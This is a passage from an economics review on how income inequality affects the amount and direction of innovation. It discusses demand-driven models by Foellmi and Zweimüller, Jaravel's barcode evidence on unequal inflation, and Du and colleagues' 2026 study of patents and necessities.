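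*Does income inequality affect green innovation?*, which covers only environmental innovation, finds that such innovation rises with inequality up to a Gini of 0.366 and falls beyond that point. Which side of the peak a country is on can depend on which incomes the Gini measures. By Chancel's pretax figures, Western Europe (0.43) and the United States (0.60) are well past the peak, but after taxes and transfers most of Western Europe is below it.

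| Study | Sample | Method | Effect of more inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | 21 OECD countries, 1870–2011 | Instrument based on communist influence | Fewer patents, but less so where credit is plentiful |
| Ongena and colleagues | US metropolitan areas | Instrument based on the Homestead Act | Fewer new firms and a smaller share of high-tech firms |
| Dorn and Kiedaisch | Large panel of countries | Regression with controls | More or fewer incoming patents, depending on population and GDP |
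| *Does income inequality affect green innovation?* | 97 countries, 1991–2018 | Panel regression with fixed effects | More green innovation up to a Gini of 0.366, then less |

The two studies that use an instrument both find harm, which is some evidence that inequality holds innovation back. But both instruments could affect innovation through channels other than inequality, and neither study measures the top 1% income share.

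An ordinary regression can easily give the wrong sign, because innovation also raises top incomes. Let β be the elasticity of the top share with respect to innovation, and γ the elasticity of innovation with respect to the top share, which is what we want to know. Let R measure how much more other influences move innovation than they move the top share, as a ratio of variances. If those influences are unrelated to each other, a regression of innovation on the top share gives:

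estimated effect = (β × R + γ) / (β² × R + 1)

Suppose β is 0.17, close to the instrumented estimates for American states, and a 1% higher top share actually reduces innovation by 0.5%. If the other influences move innovation three times as much as they move the top share, R is 9 and the estimated effect is +0.8. Inequality would appear to greatly increase innovation when it reduces it. State and year effects do not solve this problem. Unless the economist has a good instrument for inequality, it arises in every regression of this kind, including older ones such as those in Weinhold and Nair-Reichert's *Innovation, Inequality and Intellectual Property Rights* (2009), Vassilis Tselios's "Is Inequality Good for Innovation?" (2011) and Ozan Hatipoglu's cross-country study of 2012.

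Good instruments for inequality are harder to find than instruments for innovation, because most things that change inequality, such as taxes, unions, schools and land ownership, can also affect innovation directly.

Timing also makes the effect of inequality hard to measure. Bell and colleagues find that inventors most often produce their highest-impact patents in their mid-forties. If inequality keeps a ten-year-old from becoming an inventor, much of the loss will appear about 35 years later, perhaps in a different state. A regression that compares this year's patents with inequality a few years ago would miss that loss. American top income shares began their long rise around 1980, so many of the children who grew up during it are only now reaching the age when they would make their most important inventions.

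## Do richer customers change what gets invented?

Income distribution also affects innovation by changing what customers buy. A country with a few very rich people is a good market for private jets, and one with many middle-income people is a good market for washing machines, so companies have reason to invent different things in each. How much they invent in each depends largely on what they can charge.

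### Rich buyers who pay early

*Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2006) models an economy where people satisfy basic needs before they buy luxuries. Each person buys one unit of a product or none, so people who get richer buy a wider range of products rather than more of each. A company with a new product first sells it only to the rich, at a high price. Later it cuts the price and sells to everyone. Mobile phones followed roughly this path. The first hand-held model cost almost $4,000 in 1983.

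If income moves from the poor to the rich, a company can charge more for a new product at the start. But the poor take longer to become customers, and they pay less when they do. Foellmi and Zweimüller call these the price effect and the market-size effect. In their model, the price effect is larger because early profits are worth more than late ones, so inequality speeds up innovation.

Looking at workers leads to the same result. The rich in this model already buy every product, so when they get richer they only pay more for the same things. After the transfer, the poor buy fewer products, which frees workers for research. Where inequality is low, the extra growth can leave the poor better off in the long run than without the transfer.

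### When older products limit the price

*Innovation and Growth with Rich and Poor Consumers* (Zweimüller and Brunner, 2005) finds that less inequality is usually better for innovation. In its model, everyone buys one unit of a product that companies keep improving. The maker of the previous version will sell it at cost rather than lose all its customers, so the leading company can charge only for the improvement.

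If the leader wants to sell to everyone, its price depends on what the poor will pay. Let y be a poor person's income, c the cost of making either version, and k how many times better the new version is. Then:

price = y × (1 − 1/k) + c/k

If the new version is 5% better and costs $210 to make, a poor person with an income of $21,000 will pay $1,200. If redistribution raises that person's income to $23,100, the price rises to $1,300. Rich customers also pay the higher price, even though their incomes have fallen, so research becomes more profitable.

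When incomes are very unequal, the leader may sell only to the rich and leave the poor to the older version. Redistribution then pushes the leader's price down because the rich can afford less, but also pushes it up because the older version becomes more expensive, which makes the new one more attractive. More equality is certain to increase innovation if the rich are at least half of the population. If they are only the top 1% and the interest rate is 2%, the model's formula implies that more equality increases innovation only when a new version appears about twice a year. A rise in inequality can also increase innovation if it persuades the leader to stop selling to the poor. The model's prediction is therefore much less clear for the top 1% than for broad differences between rich and poor.

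### One rich buyer and four poor ones

The two models disagree mainly because existing products limit the innovator's price in one but not the other. In a small example, five people have a total income of $200,000. Each needs the first $20,000 for necessities and will spend up to a tenth of any income above that on a new product. The company charges everyone the same price, and each unit costs nothing to make. The table shows the most the company can earn, first if nothing similar exists, and then if an older product does nearly the same job, so nobody will pay more than $1,500 for the new one.

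| Incomes | Nothing similar exists | Older product limits the price |
|---|---|---|
| One of $140,000, four of $15,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| One of $80,000, four of $30,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Five of $40,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

If nothing similar exists and the research costs $11,000, the company recovers its cost only under the most unequal distribution, where one rich person will pay $12,000. Five people with equal incomes will pay only $2,000 each, or $10,000 in total. If an older product limits the price and the research costs $4,000, the company recovers its cost under the other two distributions but not under the most unequal one, where it has only one customer, who pays $1,500.

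The middle row also shows that a little redistribution can have a different effect from a lot. When nothing similar exists, the company earns less in that row than at either extreme, because it must choose between charging one customer a high price and charging five a low price.

Foellmi and Zweimüller (2016), in *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?*, put both possibilities into one model. Anyone can make any product by an old method, so an innovator can't charge more than the old method costs. People who are rich enough to buy every innovative product spend the rest of their money on traditional ones. The effect of moving income upwards then depends on who gains and who loses:

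- If neither person can afford every innovative product, innovation speeds up because the richer one pays higher mark-ups.
- If the money goes to someone who already buys every innovative product, innovation slows down because that person spends it on traditional goods.
- If both people already buy every innovative product, nothing changes.

If the top 1% already buy every new product, raising their share of income at the expense of the middle class would therefore slow innovation. If innovations are so much better than earlier products that only the very richest can afford them all, inequality mostly speeds up innovation, as in the 2006 model.

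In other models, the effect of inequality depends on similar conditions. *Inequality and Demand-Driven Innovation* (Kiedaisch and Dorn) finds that inequality is more likely to hold innovation back when each invention is only a small improvement, which makes sense because a small improvement has a close substitute. The model also fits the paper's result on incoming patents in populous countries, where even a small rich minority is a sizeable market. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2009) distinguishes between inventing new products and finding cheaper ways to make existing ones. In Foellmi and Zweimüller's summary, inequality raises growth if new luxury products drive progress and lowers it if mass production does.

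### New products and prices in American shops

The best evidence that customers' incomes affect what gets invented comes from shopping records. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2019) uses barcode data on groceries, toiletries and other household goods from 2004 to 2015. About 50,000 American households scanned what they bought and reported their income. The last row of the table uses official price data for all household spending.

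| Yearly average, 2004–2015 | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Part of spending that goes to new products | 8% | 10% |
| Price change for products already on sale | +1.87% | +1.21% |
| The same, adjusted for changes in variety | +0.54% | −0.35% |
| Price change for all household spending | +2.20% | +1.86% |

The adjustment for variety counts a new product that people want as a fall in their cost of living. This adjustment widens the inflation gap between the poorest and richest fifths from 0.66 to 0.88 percentage points a year. An earlier version of the study, whose data end in 2013, finds an unadjusted gap of 0.65 points between households earning less than $30,000 and those earning more than $100,000.

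The gap of about 0.35 points for all spending probably understates the true gap. The official data have only 256 categories, so they miss price differences between cheap and expensive products of the same kind, and much of the gap in the barcode data comes from such differences. But the barcode data cover only about 7 to 13% of household spending. A new flavour of yogurt counts as an innovation in these data, and few of the products involve advanced technology.

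### How Jaravel separated demand from other causes

Inflation could be lower for the rich simply because the products they like are easier to improve. Better products also attract more buyers, so rising sales may be a result of innovation instead of its cause. Jaravel therefore predicts demand from population changes:

1. He divides households into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they have children, and records what each group bought between 2004 and 2006.
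2. He uses census surveys to measure how fast each group grew.
3. He combines the two to predict how demand for each kind of product should have grown if every group had kept its old shopping habits.

If the number of graduates in their sixties rises quickly, for example, demand should rise for the products that group was already buying. When demand grows one percentage point faster a year, inflation is 0.42 points lower for existing products, and 0.62 points lower when changes in variety are included. Between half and all of the effect on existing products comes from lower mark-ups, because new products increase competition.

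Older groups grew fastest, and companies may find it harder to sell new products to older people. But the results are similar when Jaravel uses only differences in growth between groups of the same age. With some other controls, the effect on existing products falls to 0.23 points but is still clearly different from zero.

Companies respond to the growth of a market, not its size. If they responded to size, the middle class would benefit most from new products because it is a large market, even while incomes grew faster at the top.

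Jaravel then uses these estimates to calculate how much of the inflation gap comes from changes in the income distribution. They account for slightly more than half, or 0.34 of the 0.66 points for existing products and 0.49 of the 0.88 points when variety is included. The calculation doesn't isolate the effect of rising inequality, because it also includes spending by the many households that ordinary economic growth moved into higher income groups. It also assumes that companies respond to an increase in rich customers the same way they respond to an increase in customers of a certain age or education.

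### Does innovation for the rich add to inequality?

In a 2017 presentation, Jaravel describes how inequality can lead to more inequality through innovation. When incomes rise faster at the top, demand grows faster for premium products. Companies launch more of them, and competition then lowers the prices rich households pay. As a result, inequality in what people can buy rises more than inequality in dollar incomes.

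Organic spinach, for example, cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food lowered the official price index for food, which the government uses to adjust food stamps. The payments therefore rose more slowly, although most recipients don't buy organic food.

Top income shares don't capture this effect because they compare incomes in dollars. Suppose a household in the richest fifth had ten times the income of one in the poorest fifth in 2004, and both incomes then grew at the same rate. With the inflation gap for all spending, the richer household could buy 10.4 times as much as the poorer one by 2015. This increase is modest, and it may be larger or smaller for the top 1% than for the top fifth.

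The process becomes a loop if rich households spend the money they save on more premium products, which then attract more innovation. Jaravel calculates only one round of this process, so the strength of the feedback is unknown. The spread of luxuries to ordinary households works against the feedback. Jaravel finds little sign of that spread in packaged goods, but notes that cars and electronics could be very different.

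### Do basic products get too little research?

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities* that inequality draws research towards premium goods and away from cheaper ways to make basic goods, where improvements would benefit the most people. In the April 2026 version, they link American barcode data from 2004–2016 with companies' accounts and patents.

They find that products spread from rich to poor, but slowly. In the 12 years after a company enters a product category, its average price there falls by about 21%, while its average customer's income rank falls by only about four percentiles. This fits Jaravel's view that the process is weak in packaged goods.

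Companies that sell more to the rich also have four to six times as many patents for each dollar of sales. This ratio may exaggerate the difference because the patents cover a company's whole business, while the sales include only purchases that households scanned. The companies with the most patents include Apple and Microsoft, which earn most of their money from sales outside the scanned data.

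Du and colleagues calculate each company's exposure to inequality from the states where its customers live. They predict each state's Gini coefficient from its level in 2004 and the trend in other states, so that a local boom does not distort the result. A company with one standard deviation more exposure files 5.3% fewer patents. The fall is 8.7% among companies that sell more to the poor, while the estimate for the others is small and not statistically significant.

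This is suggestive but not strong evidence. The trend in other states is almost the same for every state, so the method mainly compares companies whose customers lived in unequal states in 2004 with companies whose customers didn't. The 2008 recession, for example, could have reduced the first group's patents if it hit those companies harder. The difference between companies that serve the poor and those that serve the rich also shrinks when patents with more legal claims are given more weight.

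Du and colleagues then build a model in which companies lower the cost of existing products, new competitors enter, and inventors create new luxuries. Growth depends on progress in the most basic products, because slow progress there keeps workers making them. When the Gini rises from 0.4 to 0.5, innovation falls for every kind of product, and it falls most for necessities.

In this model, a rise of 0.01 in the Gini lowers long-run growth by about 0.06 percentage points a year. Reducing the American after-tax Gini from 0.48 to 0.44 would raise growth from 1.6% to about 1.84%, and after 30 years incomes would be 7% higher than without the reduction. Du and colleagues also estimate that returning to the after-tax inequality of the 1970s would raise average welfare by about 70%. That estimate seems too large to take literally, and it depends on the faster growth lasting forever.

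The model also holds mark-ups fixed, so an innovator cannot earn a higher margin from richer customers. That removes much of the price effect that makes inequality good for innovation in Foellmi and Zweimüller's 2006 model.

### More innovation or different innovation?

Jaravel's results are good evidence that demand changes the direction of innovation, but little evidence on whether it changes the total amount. If companies launch 100 premium and 100 basic products a year and demand then shifts towards the rich, they might launch 120 premium and 80 basic products, which leaves the total unchanged, or 120 and 100, which raises it. Jaravel compares product categories with each other, so he would find premium products gaining on basic ones in either case.

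Du and colleagues conclude that inequality reduces the amount of innovation. But their patent estimates compare companies, and their growth figure comes from a model that leaves out one of the main arguments for the opposite view. Direct estimates of inequality's effect on patenting don't settle the question either. Inequality's effect on the direction of innovation is therefore much better established than its effect on the amount, at least for the kinds of products Americans buy in supermarkets.
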